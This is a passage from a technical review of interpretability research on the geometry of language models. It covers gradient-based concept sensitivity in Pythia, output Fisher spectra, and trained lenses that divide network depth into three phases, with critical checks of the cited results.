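Measures computed from the predicted probabilities, such as the loss, the prediction change and the Fisher term, avoid the problem. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, computes the distance between a model's predicted distributions for every pair of contexts, then checks whether two models rank the pairs in the same order. Across ten models from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the average rank correlation was 0.88, compared with 0.62 for distances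 between hidden states in the middle layer and 0.61 in the last. So independently trained models are more alike in which contexts they give similar predictions than in how they arrange their hidden states. On a related measure based on the meaning of sampled words, predictions also get closer to human sentence completions as Pythia models get larger, and between the first and last checkpoints in both Pythia and OLMo.

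These measures have the opposite weakness, because they can miss differences between hidden states. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) proves that the logit distance between two models is always at least twice the prediction change, so a very small D guarantees a small K. The guarantee in the other direction is almost useless because it involves a factor that grows as the smallest token probability shrinks, and that is at least 20 million for a vocabulary of Pythia's size. Two models can make nearly identical predictions while their hidden states differ in ways that no linear map can undo, if the differences mainly affect tokens with almost no probability. A measure based on predictions is therefore the right one for what a model predicts, but it can't replace a description of how the hidden states are arranged.

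### A possible origin in training

Xu suggests that the pattern may follow from how next-token training works. Suppose a context in the training data continues with "cup" three times out of four and with "glass" otherwise. The loss is lowest when their logits differ by ln 3, about 1.1. For tokens that never follow this context, the best probability is zero, which requires a logit infinitely far below those of "cup" and "glass". The gap between plausible and implausible tokens can therefore keep growing after the difference between "cup" and "glass" has settled.

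*Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) proves that gradient descent behaves this way when the context vectors are fixed and training adjusts only a linear output layer. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) extends the analysis to context vectors that change in training, and finds that the part of the logits that depends only on which tokens can follow comes to dominate. If this part takes up the large singular values, the small ones would carry the finer distinctions among plausible tokens.

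Only half of this explanation fits the measurements. Relative to random changes, changes in the bottom band shift probability between the two leading candidates more than changes in the top band do. If the top band separated plausible from implausible tokens, changing it should mainly move probability between the leading pair and the rest of the vocabulary. But the share of probability moved this way was not larger for the top band than for the bottom band in any of the Pythia models.

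Xu measured ten fully trained models and no earlier checkpoints, so nobody knows when the pattern appears. However, its starting point follows from the formulas. An untrained model gives all tokens nearly the same probability, and when every p_t equals 1/V, the Fisher term is D/(2V) for any change. The consequence spectrum is then flat, with a value of 1 in every band, so the peak at the bottom has to develop during training. Pythia's public checkpoints could show whether the peak develops in the first 1,000 steps, while the write matrices are turning towards the leading output directions, or gradually over the rest of the run.

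## Directions to which the loss and the prediction are sensitive

Variance is a poor guide to what affects a prediction, so one can instead rank the directions of a hidden state by how much a small step along them changes the loss or the prediction. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) ranks them by their effect on the loss, in every layer of two Pythia models and at 19 points in training. Within the first 1,000 steps, the loss became more sensitive to the directions encoding most of the linguistic concepts examined than to control directions. Picozzi ranks directions by their effect on the predicted distribution, and finds that the token probabilities largely determine how many directions a prediction depends on.

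### The average gradient outer product

Take one position in a text, and let g be the gradient of the next-token loss there with respect to the hidden state at the same position after layer ℓ, in the checkpoint from step t. A small step of length ε along a unit vector v changes the loss by about ε(g · v). The average gradient outer product (AGOP) is

G_{ℓ,t} = (1/N) Σ g gᵀ,

where the sum runs over N positions from many texts. The number vᵀGv is the average of (g · v)². It measures how steeply the loss changes along v, whether up or down.

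Suppose hidden states have two coordinates, and the gradients at four positions are (0.6, 0.1), (−0.6, 0.1), (0.4, −0.1) and (−0.4, −0.1). Their average is zero, although the loss responds to movement at every position. The diagonal entries of the AGOP matrix G average the squared gradients, so they don't cancel. They are 0.26 and 0.01, and the other entries are zero, so the eigenvectors of G are the two axes. A step of 0.1 along the first axis changes the loss by 0.04 or 0.06, depending on the position, while the same step along the second changes it by only 0.01. If the hidden states vary ten times as much along the second axis, that axis ranks first in their covariance matrix but last in G.

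A small step of fixed length therefore changes the loss most, in the mean-square sense, along the leading eigenvectors of G. These eigenvectors don't determine which way to step to lower the loss, because the same step can lower it at one position and raise it at another.

Poorly predicted tokens dominate this average. The squared length of the logit gradient p − e_y is between 0.01 and 0.02 when the model gives the actual next token a probability of 0.9, and between 0.81 and 1.62 when that probability is 0.1.

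G also depends on everything between layer ℓ and the loss, so it can change while the hidden states stay the same. An extreme case is the faulty unembedding of Pythia-1B at step 116,000. *Learning to Read Out* combines the hidden states of the final checkpoint with unembeddings from other steps. The loss is 1.93 with the unembedding from step 102,000, 4.06 with the faulty one, and 1.78 with the one from step 130,000. Wang and colleagues don't use the checkpoint from step 116,000, so this fault doesn't affect their results.

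### Twelve concepts in two Pythia models

The study covers all 24 layers of Pythia-410M and all 16 of Pythia-1B, at checkpoints from step 1 to step 143,000, with the step number roughly doubling each time. Wang and colleagues estimate G from 1,000 Wikipedia passages, using up to eight positions from each.

To locate a concept, they train a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts a label from the hidden state. The probe's weights define the concept subspace. Part of speech has 16 classes and gives 15 directions, while a numerical quantity such as a token's frequency gives one. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace, its share of the squared gradient is

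π = tr(UᵀGU) / tr(G),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The chance level for k directions is again k/d, or 1.5% for 15 directions in Pythia-410M.

Probes can also succeed by memorising words. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues assign each word a random label and train a control probe on those labels. They divide each subspace's share by k/d, take the base-2 logarithm, and subtract the control's value from the concept's. They call the result Concept Energy. A value of 1 means the concept subspace has twice the control's share. The table gives medians over the layers and checkpoints of Pythia-410M from step 64 on.

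| Concept | Concept Energy | Share relative to control |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of a token on its own | 1.01 | 2.0 |
| Log-probability given the previous token | 0.46 | 1.4 |
| What the previous token adds to this | 0.34 | 1.3 |
| Log-probability given the previous two tokens | 0.30 | 1.2 |
| What the second token back adds | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| Part of speech | 0.38 | 1.3 |
| Type of grammatical relation | 0.18 | 1.1 |
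| Distance to the word it depends on | 0.16 | 1.1 |
| Depth in the sentence's grammatical tree | 0.08 | 1.1 |
| Type of named entity | 0.34 | 1.3 |
| Broad meaning of a noun | 0.20 | 1.1 |
| Broad meaning of a verb | 0.10 | 1.1 |

Most of these differences are small. Even at twice the chance level, a 15-direction subspace would contain only 3% of the squared gradient. For grammatical distance, grammatical depth and the two measures that use two previous tokens, the concept subspace's share stayed near or below the chance level for much of training. Its Concept Energy was positive because the control's share was even lower.

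During the first 32 steps, Concept Energy was close to zero and positive in only 55% of layer and checkpoint combinations in Pythia-410M and 59% in Pythia-1B. From step 64 on, these figures were 87% and 90%. For most of the grammatical and semantic concepts, Concept Energy peaked by step 1,000 and then declined without disappearing. For token frequency, however, it was high late in training, especially in deep layers, most of which had no early peak. Most other concepts had their highest values in shallow layers.

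Like the write matrices' alignment with the unembedding, Concept Energy for most grammatical and semantic concepts therefore rises while the loss is falling quickly, then declines while the loss continues to improve.

Wang and colleagues compute a new G and train a new probe at every checkpoint, so a rise in Concept Energy could have two causes. The loss may become more sensitive to the directions that already encode a concept, or the concept may move into directions to which the loss was already sensitive. Applying the probe from one checkpoint to the G of another would separate the two. Wang and colleagues don't track the eigenvectors of G between checkpoints, so it is unknown how far the directions to which the loss is most sensitive rotate. They measure the number of these directions with the participation ratio of G, which has a median of about 85 out of 1,024 in Pythia-410M.

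### Whether sensitivity comes before the concept

Wang and colleagues propose that the loss becomes sensitive to a concept's directions before the concept becomes easy to read from the hidden states. They compare the first clear peak in Concept Energy with the steepest rise in the difference between the probe's score and the control probe's score. The peak came first for 11 of the 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and for 9 in Pythia-1B. Part of speech was an exception in both models.

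The result depends heavily on using the first peak. The curve had more than one peak in about 45% of layers and concepts. Using the highest point instead put the energy event first for 8 concepts in Pythia-410M and 7 in Pythia-1B. Using the step at which half of the total energy had accumulated put it first for only 4 concepts in each model.

Noise may partly explain why energy peaks before the probe improves. A noisy curve tends to have several peaks, and the first is often early. Wang and colleagues filter out small peaks, but noise is larger for concepts with fewer probe directions, and is about four times as large for token frequency as for part of speech. The two concepts with the most directions, part of speech and grammatical relation, had the fewest extra peaks. Their energy peaked less than one checkpoint interval before the probe improved, or not before it at all.

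The evidence about the model's own behaviour is somewhat clearer. In Pythia-410M, Concept Energy for subject–verb agreement peaked at about step 360, close to when the probe's score rose fastest, at about step 300. The model's preference for grammatical sentences grew fastest later, at about step 1,400.

Wang and colleagues conclude from these results that neither the total loss nor probe scores fully show how a concept develops, and that the loss may act on a concept repeatedly, even after the probe's score has levelled off. But they don't compare Concept Energy with the loss curve, so the study doesn't show that concepts form while the loss stays flat. Most first peaks come early in training, when the loss is falling fastest. Wang and colleagues also caution that a sensitive direction doesn't prove that the model uses the concept.

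### The output Fisher and its effective dimension

Picozzi starts from the predicted probabilities p for one context. With w̄ = Σ_a p_a w_a as the average row of the unembedding under these probabilities, the output Fisher is

H = Σ_a p_a (w_a − w̄)(w_a − w̄)ᵀ.

H is the covariance matrix of the token rows, each weighted by its probability. The Fisher term for a small change δh to the final hidden state is ½ δhᵀHδh. Picozzi applies the same measure at an earlier layer by using JᵀHJ, where the matrix J describes how a small change at that layer alters the final state.

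If "cup" and "glass" each have a probability of one half, H has a single non-zero eigenvalue. Its eigenvector is the difference between the two tokens' rows. This is the only direction along which a small step changes the prediction. When more tokens are plausible, small steps along more directions change it.

Before computing the eigenvalues, Picozzi changes the coordinates so that the unembedding amplifies every direction equally. This removes the dependence on coordinates seen in Xu's bands. In the new coordinates, the squared length of a change equals its logit distance D, so the eigenvalue for a direction is twice the ratio F/D along it. The spectrum therefore measures how much a logit change of a given size can change the prediction.

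The effective dimension counts the eigenvalues that are large compared with a chosen cutoff α:

N_eff(α) = Σ_k λ_k / (λ_k + α).

An eigenvalue far above α adds nearly 1 to the effective dimension, an eigenvalue equal to α adds 0.5, and an eigenvalue far below α adds almost 0. For eigenvalues of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the effective dimension is 1.5 at α = 0.01 and 2.4 at α = 0.001. Unlike the effective rank, the effective dimension depends on α as well as the spectrum.

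Picozzi predicts the whole spectrum without computing any eigenvalues. Each token's weight is its probability times the squared distance between its row and the average row, and the sorted weights are the predicted eigenvalues. This would be exact if the differences between the token rows and their average were perpendicular to one another. It fails when the choice is between two tokens, because it predicts two nonzero eigenvalues instead of one. It works much better when many tokens are plausible.

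Picozzi finalized the method using Pythia and GPT-2, then tested it on nine models from five other families, with 64 new contexts for each model. The table gives the typical factor by which predicted eigenvalues 8 to 32 were wrong, and the error in effective dimension as a fraction of its maximum. The last two columns compare these errors with those of a baseline that assumes all eigenvalues are equal, measured on a separate set of 16 contexts per model.

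| Family | Eigenvalues wrong by a factor of | Error in effective dimension | Baseline's eigenvalue error | Baseline's dimension error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 1.15 | 0.027 | 6.2 times as large | 7.8 times as large |
| GPT-Neo | 1.19 | 0.031 | 4.9 times | 7.9 times |
| Mamba | 1.22 | 0.046 | 5.4 times | 6.4 times |
| Qwen2 | 1.23 | 0.036 | 6.3 times | 7.9 times |
| RWKV | 1.21 | 0.052 | 9.2 times | 6.5 times |

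Equal eigenvalues are a weak baseline, since the eigenvalues of trained models fall roughly in inverse proportion to their rank. In a second, more informative comparison, Picozzi predicted the effective dimension of 14 models from seven families using only the sorted probabilities, without the distances between token rows. This worked better than the full method in all seven families. Including the distances improved only the predictions of how steeply the eigenvalues fall, and it did so in every family.

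The effective dimension therefore mostly reflects how widely the model spreads its probability over tokens. It is close to a measure of uncertainty and reveals little about how the hidden states are arranged. These tests use fully trained models, but the starting point is known, as it is for Xu's consequence spectrum. An untrained model's eigenvalues are all nearly equal in Picozzi's coordinates, so the effective dimension, measured relative to the largest eigenvalue, starts near its maximum and has to fall as the model learns to favour some tokens.

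### Training checkpoints, model sizes and human readers

Picozzi used training checkpoints to test a different property, namely which pairs of contexts receive similar predictions. The tests covered ten checkpoints from each of four independently trained runs. Picozzi fitted a formula for the agreement between runs on half of the contexts and used it to predict their agreement on the other half. The formula assumes that the runs differ from a common pattern in statistically similar ways. Through step 16, the median error was 0.25 to 0.31 on a correlation scale, and for many pairs the formula produced no value. From step 256 on, it always produced a value, and the median error was below 0.014. The formula therefore begins to hold at about the time that the initial collapse of the hidden states ends in Billa's measurements.

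Picozzi compared language models' sentence completions with people's, using a separate language model to represent their meanings as vectors. Across six Pythia sizes from 70M to 2.8B, the squared distance between model and human completions fell from about 0.34 to 0.30. Agreement between models and people on which contexts have similar completions barely changed, at 0.82 to 0.85. Training reduced the distance more than increasing model size did. On a second set of texts, the distance fell by 0.12 between the first and last checkpoints of Pythia-160M, and by 0.11 in OLMo-2 1B.

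Picozzi also fitted a straight line relating a model's prediction error on human completions to its agreement with people about which contexts are similar. The line was fitted to the Pythia sizes and five checkpoints of Pythia-160M, then applied unchanged to five checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B and five models from other families. Predicted and measured agreement correlated at 0.76, and the predictions were typically off by 0.029. Prediction error is therefore related to this kind of geometry across training, size and model family, although the error here is measured against human answers and isn't the ordinary next-token loss.

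### The token that occurs and the tokens the model expects

AGOP uses the token that actually comes next, while the output Fisher uses the model's own probabilities. At the final hidden state, the gradient is g = w̄ − w_y. If the next token y really followed the model's distribution p, the average of g gᵀ would be exactly H. If tokens instead occur with frequencies f, the average is

Cov_f(w) + (w̄_p − w̄_f)(w̄_p − w̄_f)ᵀ,

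where Cov_f(w) is the covariance of the token rows under f, and w̄_p and w̄_f are the average rows under p and f. The second term comes from the model's systematic error. When p equals f, this term vanishes and the first becomes H.

The table shows the two measures for a choice between "cup" and "glass" along the line joining their rows, which are 1 apart.

| Model's probability for "cup" | Actual frequency of "cup" | Using actual tokens | Using the model's probabilities |
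|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the third row, the model is too confident. The loss is very sensitive to a step towards "glass", but the output Fisher is small because the model gives one token nearly all the probability. In the last row, the two measures agree even though the prediction is poor. At a probability of one half, both possible tokens give gradients of the same length, so their frequencies don't affect the comparison.

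*Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (2026) applies the same idea to weights. When the next tokens come from the model, a weight's Fisher value depends on how much its effect on the logits varies across the possible next tokens.

Picozzi computes a separate spectrum for each context, whereas the participation ratio of 85 that Wang and colleagues report for G comes from many contexts together. On natural text, the five largest eigenvalues in Picozzi's spectra make up 55% of the total, which limits the participation ratio to at most about 17. The models and layers differ, but the ratio for many contexts together should be higher if each prediction depends on a few directions and different contexts use different ones.

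### Whether these measures follow the loss

In these results, Concept Energy has no fixed relation to the loss. For part of speech, it rises and then falls while the loss improves, and for token frequency it returns to a high level late in training.

Part of the relation between loss and output geometry is mathematically necessary. Picozzi proves that if two models' losses are both close to the lowest achievable loss, their predictions must place the same contexts near one another. An effective dimension computed from the probabilities alone must also be similar in the two models, but the bound is loose. If each loss is 0.01 above the minimum, the bound allows an average difference of up to 40 dimensions at a cutoff of 0.01.

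Picozzi's measurements fit this pattern. From Pythia-70M to Pythia-1.4B, the typical divergence from Pythia-6.9B's predictions fell from 1.07 to 0.23, and the rank correlation between each model's distances and those of Pythia-6.9B rose from 0.78 to 0.93. But both measures come from the same predicted probabilities, so they are weak evidence about how the hidden states are arranged.

A better test would compare models of different sizes at equal loss. Picozzi did this for factual knowledge by tracking when Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M learned 300 facts. Matching the two models by loss left a median difference of 2.1 facts, about a third of the difference when matching them by training step. The same matching could be used to compare the AGOP spectra of checkpoints. If the spectra agreed at equal loss but not at equal steps, the sensitive directions would follow the loss more closely than training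 time.

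## Where each layer holds the information that predicts the next token

The unembedding reads only the last layer's hidden state. A middle layer can hold much of the same information along other directions that the unembedding would miss. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) looks for these directions by training a separate map for each layer that converts its hidden states into the model's final prediction. The maps act most strongly on certain directions, and in eight fully trained models these directions changed more between neighbouring layers near the start and end of the network than in the long middle part.

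Lombardo and colleagues divide each network by depth into three phases on this basis. A token position goes through all three whenever the model makes a prediction, whereas the phases that Li and colleagues observed occur over the course of training.

### The logit lens and why it fails at early layers

The simplest way to read a prediction from a middle layer is the logit lens. It skips the remaining layers and applies the final normalisation and the unembedding directly to the hidden state h_ℓ after layer ℓ:

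softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ)).

The logit lens treats everything that later layers add to the residual stream as zero. It works reasonably well in GPT-2, but Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) showed in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that it doesn't in several other model families. In BLOOM and the 125M OPT model, it often ranks the current input token first in more than half of the layers, so after "She poured the milk into the", it would return "the".

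The logit lens is also biased towards some tokens. Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability it gives each token over many positions in GPT-Neo-2.7B and compared these averages with the final layer's. The divergence was 4 to 5 bits for most layers. For comparison, the averages of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B, two separately trained models, diverge by only 0.0068 bits.

These failures have several causes. The later layers' additions are not zero on average, so leaving them out removes a constant that the unembedding relies on. A few directions also have extremely high variance at some layers but not at others. In Pythia-12B, two such directions appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance matrix from that layer on. Even without these directions, the covariance matrices of two layers become less alike the further apart the layers are, and the last layer often differs sharply from the layers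 before it.

### Training a correction for each layer

A trained lens adds a correction before the unembedding. In Lombardo and colleagues' notation, its prediction at layer ℓ is

softmax(W_U norm((I + A_ℓ) h_ℓ + b_ℓ)),

where I is the identity matrix, A_ℓ is a matrix with d rows and d columns, and b_ℓ is a vector. The vector replaces the missing average of the later additions. The matrix moves information from the directions where layer ℓ keeps it to those that the unembedding reads. If both are zero, the result is the logit lens.

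Training adjusts only A_ℓ and b_ℓ, to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's final prediction to the lens's prediction. The lens therefore learns to match the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Any information about the next token that the model doesn't use won't help reduce this divergence.

The trained lens works far better than the logit lens. In the two largest models that Lombardo and colleagues studied, the trained lens's top token at layer 1 matches the model's own top prediction at about 20% of positions. The logit lens matches it at about 1% of positions in the early layers. So even the first layers hold some information about the prediction, but not where the unembedding can read it.

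### From a correction to a lens subspace

Lombardo and colleagues take the singular value decomposition of A_ℓ. They define the lens subspace as the span of the k leading right-singular vectors, the directions on which the lens's correction acts most strongly.

Suppose hidden states have two coordinates and the unembedding decides between "cup" and "glass" by the first coordinate alone. At some middle layer the first coordinate is always 0, while the second is 3 in contexts that call for "cup" and −3 in those that call for "glass". The logit lens finds no difference between these contexts. A trained lens can copy the second coordinate into the first:

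A = [0 1; 0 0],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The only non-zero singular value is 1 and its right-singular vector is (0, 1), so the lens subspace for k = 1 is the second axis, where this layer holds the information.

Lombardo and colleagues compare the subspaces of consecutive layers by the k principal angles θ_r between them. Subspace overlap depends on the same angles, but the similarity is the mean of their cosines, not of the squared cosines:

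similarity = (1/k) Σ_r cos θ_r.

These cosines are the singular values of Q_1ᵀQ_2, where the columns of Q_1 are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the first subspace and those of Q_2 do the same for the second. For two planes with principal angles of 0° and 60°, the similarity is 0.75 and the overlap is 0.625. The two measures differ much more for random subspaces, as the table shows for large widths.

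| k as a share of the width | Chance overlap | Chance similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 15% | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.64 |

A similarity of 0.6 is thus about twice chance at k = 15% of the width, and slightly below chance at 50%.

### Three phases of depth

Lombardo and colleagues trained lenses for four Qwen2.5 models, from 1.5B to 32B parameters, and four OLMo-2 models, from 1B to 32B. They used the same 226 million tokens of web text, scientific papers and code for every model. In all eight models, the similarity of consecutive lens subspaces rises with depth, stays nearly level and then falls. They placed one boundary at the end of the rise and another at the start of the fall. They then used separate text to measure the hidden states and the updates, which are the vectors each layer adds to the stream.

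| | First phase | Middle phase | Last phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the layers | 19.8% | 59.0% | 21.2% |
| Similarity of consecutive lens subspaces | rises | high and nearly level | falls |
| Effective rank of the hidden states | rises to a peak | stable | roughly constant |
| Effective rank of the updates | rises | peaks | falls in 7 of 8 models |
| Length of the updates | grows | grows | grows sharply, up to tenfold |
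| Trained lens ranks the final token first | at 20% of positions, rising to 35% | rises to about 56% | rises further |
| Logit lens ranks the final token first | about 1% | 3–10% | 30–50% |

In the first phase, the updates spread the hidden states over more directions. The final token is among the trained lens's top five candidates nearly twice as often as it ranks first. Lombardo and colleagues call this phase "Seeding Multiplexing" because they think the early layers place several candidates in the residual stream at once, along overlapping directions. They give a starting rate of 20% in their summary but report 28–33% at layer 1 elsewhere, which would leave only a small rise to the 35% at the end of the phase.

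In the middle phase, the hidden states stop spreading out, though in Qwen2.5-1.5B their effective rank dips by about 80 dimensions. The token the model eventually predicts moves ahead of its competitors in the trained lens but barely shows up in the logit lens. The model therefore seems to narrow down its prediction before moving it to where the unembedding reads it. Lombardo and colleagues call this "Hoisting Overriding".

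That move happens in the last phase, "Focal Convergence". The updates become much longer and most of their variance lies along fewer directions, while the logit lens catches up with the trained lens. Lombardo and colleagues write in their summary that the effective rank concentrates in this phase, but this applies only to the updates, since the effective rank of the hidden states stays about the same.

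In the first phase of Qwen2.5, the MLPs' updates are 2.4 to 3.2 times as long as those from attention, while in OLMo-2 the two are closer in length. In the last phase, the MLPs' updates are longer in all eight models. The similarity profile has much the same shape in both families, so its shape doesn't seem to depend on which component makes the longer updates in the first phase.

Updates are also nearly perpendicular to the stream throughout. Lombardo and colleagues connect this with the idea of overlapping candidates, but chance alone would produce nearly right angles in models this wide, as it would for the angles Guda measured. The differences between phases are more informative, with the absolute cosine between update and stream lowest in the middle phase in seven of the eight models and highest in the last phase in all eight.

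### How the phases grow with the number of layers

For each model family, Lombardo and colleagues fit lines relating the length of each phase to the number of layers. In Qwen2.5, each additional layer adds 0.11 layers to the first phase, 0.89 to the middle one and none to the last. In OLMo-2, it adds 0.26, 0.62 and 0.11. They conclude that the middle phase grows in proportion to depth while the outer two stay nearly constant, and that deeper models use their extra layers mainly to choose between candidates.

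The table uses the example of a 32-layer model with the average shares whose depth is doubled to 64 layers. The last row shows what would happen if every phase doubled in length.

| | First phase | Middle phase | Last phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers, average shares | 6.3 | 18.9 | 6.8 |
| 64 layers, with the Qwen2.5 slopes | 9.9 | 47.4 | 6.8 |
| 64 layers, with the OLMo-2 slopes | 14.7 | 38.7 | 10.3 |
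| 64 layers, if every phase doubled | 12.7 | 37.8 | 13.6 |

The middle phase grows from 59% to 74% of the network with the Qwen2.5 slopes, but only to about 61% with the OLMo-2 slopes, which also make the first phase more than double. The conclusion that the outer phases barely grow therefore fits Qwen2.5 well. In OLMo-2 it holds at most for the last phase, unless OLMo-2's first phase is much longer than the average over both families.

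The number of models is also small. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B both have 28 layers, so the Qwen2.5 lines are fitted to only three different depths. The nearly perfect fit for the start of the last phase (R² of 0.99 or more in both families) doesn't mean much by itself. The method always places this boundary in the second half of the network, so it has to move to a later layer as depth increases.

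Deeper models in these families are mostly wider too, but two pairs of models differ in depth and share a width of 5,120. The 14B and 32B Qwen2.5 models have 48 and 64 layers, and the 13B and 32B OLMo-2 models have 40 and 64. Comparing the phases within each pair would isolate the effect of depth better than fitting a line through all four models.

### Which directions the correction picks out

The matrix A_ℓ describes what the lens changes rather than what it reads. If the coordinate that decides between "cup" and "glass" already lies where the unembedding reads it, the lens can leave it unchanged. The lens subspace then excludes that coordinate, however important it is for the prediction.

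The opposite error is also possible, because the lens subspace can include a direction that contains nothing about the next token. Suppose the second coordinate in the earlier example contains only a large difference in style. Because the final normalisation divides by the length of the whole vector, the lens may do best to delete this coordinate, with A = [0 0; 0 −1]. The right-singular vector is again (0, 1), so the lens subspace is the same as before. The high-variance directions that Belrose and colleagues found in Pythia-12B are natural candidates for such deletion.

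Both problems affect the interpretation of the last phase. Near the output, a lens has little left to correct, so A_ℓ should be small and its leading directions may be largely arbitrary. A fall in similarity would then partly reflect the shrinking correction. It also wouldn't show that the subspace turns towards the unembedding, because the similarity only compares neighbouring layers. The logit lens's rising success rate is better evidence for that. One could avoid both problems by using the leading right-singular vectors of W_U(I + A_ℓ), which include the directions that need no correction. At the output, where A_ℓ is zero, these vectors span exactly the unembedding subspace.

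Another difficulty is that quite different corrections can give nearly the same predictions. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) trained full lenses for GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, and lenses whose corrections were limited to rank 64. At the final layer, the restricted lens's divergence from the model was within 7% of the full lens's. But when they reduced the full lens's correction to its 64 leading directions after training, its divergence rose by 54%, and those directions held only 59% of the correction's squared size.

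The restricted lens had therefore found a different solution rather than the leading part of the full one. A correction only has to be right for hidden states that the model produces, and only in ways that affect the output. Many matrices meet these conditions, and their singular vectors can differ. If Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2 behave like GPT-2 Small, part of the lens subspace depends on which of these matrices training happened to find. Training two lenses for the same layer on different text would show how large this part is. If their subspaces were no more alike than those of neighbouring layers, small changes in the similarity profile would mean little.

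Lombardo and colleagues justify their use of a few leading directions with their earlier work, *Low-Rank Lens for Scalable LLMs Interpretability* (Trimigno, Lombardo and Cagnoni, 2026). There, they trained corrections with a rank of about 3% of the width, which came close to full lenses in models of up to 32B parameters. But the GPT-2 Small experiment shows that the leading directions of a full lens are not necessarily enough.

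Trimigno and colleagues' direct evidence about full lenses is also inconsistent. For OLMo-2, they report an average effective rank below 3% of the width and a participation ratio near half the width. Under the standard definitions, a spectrum's participation ratio never exceeds its effective rank, so the two figures can't both be right. They also note that the leading half of the directions holds most of the squared size, but the leading half holds at least half of the squared size in any matrix.

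### Whether the model uses what the lens reads

A trained lens can find the final prediction at a layer where the model hasn't computed it yet. After "She poured the milk into the", an early hidden state may encode little more than the words "milk" and "into". The lens can learn from its training text that "cup" usually follows these words and rank it first, while the model may not make this connection until ten layers later.

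Common tokens probably account for much of the early success. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung et al., 2025) applied trained lenses to four other models. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the lens's top token was one of the ten most frequent tokens at more than 75% of positions, compared with about a third for the final prediction. About 80% of these early predictions changed by the last layer. The fifth that stayed the same made up about 15% of all positions, while the first layer's predictions of rarer tokens were nearly always wrong. If Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2 are similar, most of the 20% at layer 1 consists of words such as "the" and "of", which is little evidence for a set of candidates specific to the context.

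Gupta and colleagues also checked whether lens training causes this preference by favouring common tokens. They trained a lens in which "the" counted one-thousandth as much as usual. It was still the second most frequent top token in the early layers, so its frequency in training isn't the whole explanation. But they tested only one token, and the test doesn't separate the hidden state's contribution from that of the constant vector b_ℓ. Giving the lens the average hidden state instead of a real one would show what it predicts without information about the context.

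The best evidence that lenses pick out directions that affect the model's predictions comes from removing them. Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions whose removal most changed the lens's prediction at layer 18 of Pythia-410M, then removed each one from the model's hidden states at that layer. Across directions, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model.

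This supports lenses in general more than it supports Lombardo and colleagues' use of them. The directions came from a search for large effects on the prediction rather than from the singular vectors of the correction. Layer 18 is also three quarters of the way through the network. In Pythia-160M, Belrose and colleagues swapped the components along the ten most influential directions between texts and compared the resulting shifts in the lens's and the model's predictions. The shifts agreed less in the early layers than in the late ones, so the support is weakest in the early layers, where the first phase lies.

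Gupta and colleagues found a change with depth in an experiment that didn't use a lens. They took the hidden state at the answer position of a question about sentiment and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with one of the letters A to D when they did this in the early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in the later layers, where the hidden state evidently determined which answers were possible. In three of the four models, this switch happened at about the layer where the trained lens first ranked all the valid options at the top. In Llama3-8B, the lens ranked them at the top only at a later layer.

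*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which gives a different picture of the middle layers. It measures how a small change to a hidden state would alter the final hidden states at the same and later positions, averaged over 1,000 prompts. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. Through successive layers, the lens showed words about arithmetic, then "nine", then "seven". The next piece of the copied sentence appeared only in the last layers. Unlike the Jacobian lens, a trained lens learns only to imitate the output, so it tends to skip such intermediate results.

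Both lenses show the final layers shifting to predict the next token. Their results differ in the early layers, because the Jacobian lens's output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the network. They also differ in the middle layers. The trained lens shows a choice between candidates for the next token there, but the same layers may also be processing content that the model won't write until much later, if at all. A lens subspace contains such information only if that information helps to predict the next token.

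### Boundaries on a smooth curve

As k grows, the subspaces include more of the correction but become harder to tell apart, which makes the phases less distinct. At k = d, the subspaces are all identical. Lombardo and colleagues therefore locate the phase boundaries using k = 5%, 10% and 15% of the width. At a width of 5,120, that is 256 to 768 directions, many more than the 50 that Ruscio and Thompson usually use for the unembedding subspace.

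The boundaries differ by one to three layers between these values of k. This matters little in a 64-layer model, but OLMo-2 1B has only 16 layers. Its first phase covers about a fifth of them, or roughly three layers, so the uncertainty can be as large as the phase.

A more basic problem is that the method always returns three phases. It smooths the similarity profile and splits it at the middle layer. In the first half, it draws a straight line from the first point to the middle one and places a boundary at the layer where the profile is furthest from this line. It does the same in the second half.

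This method gives three phases even for a smooth curve. Suppose the similarity follows 1 − |u|³, where u runs from −1 at the first layer to 1 at the last. In the first half, the curve is farthest from the line at |u| = 1/√3, or 0.577, where |u| − |u|³ peaks. This point is 21.1% of the way through the network. By symmetry, the phases make up 21.1%, 57.7% and 21.1% of the layers, close to the reported averages of 19.8%, 59.0% and 21.2%.

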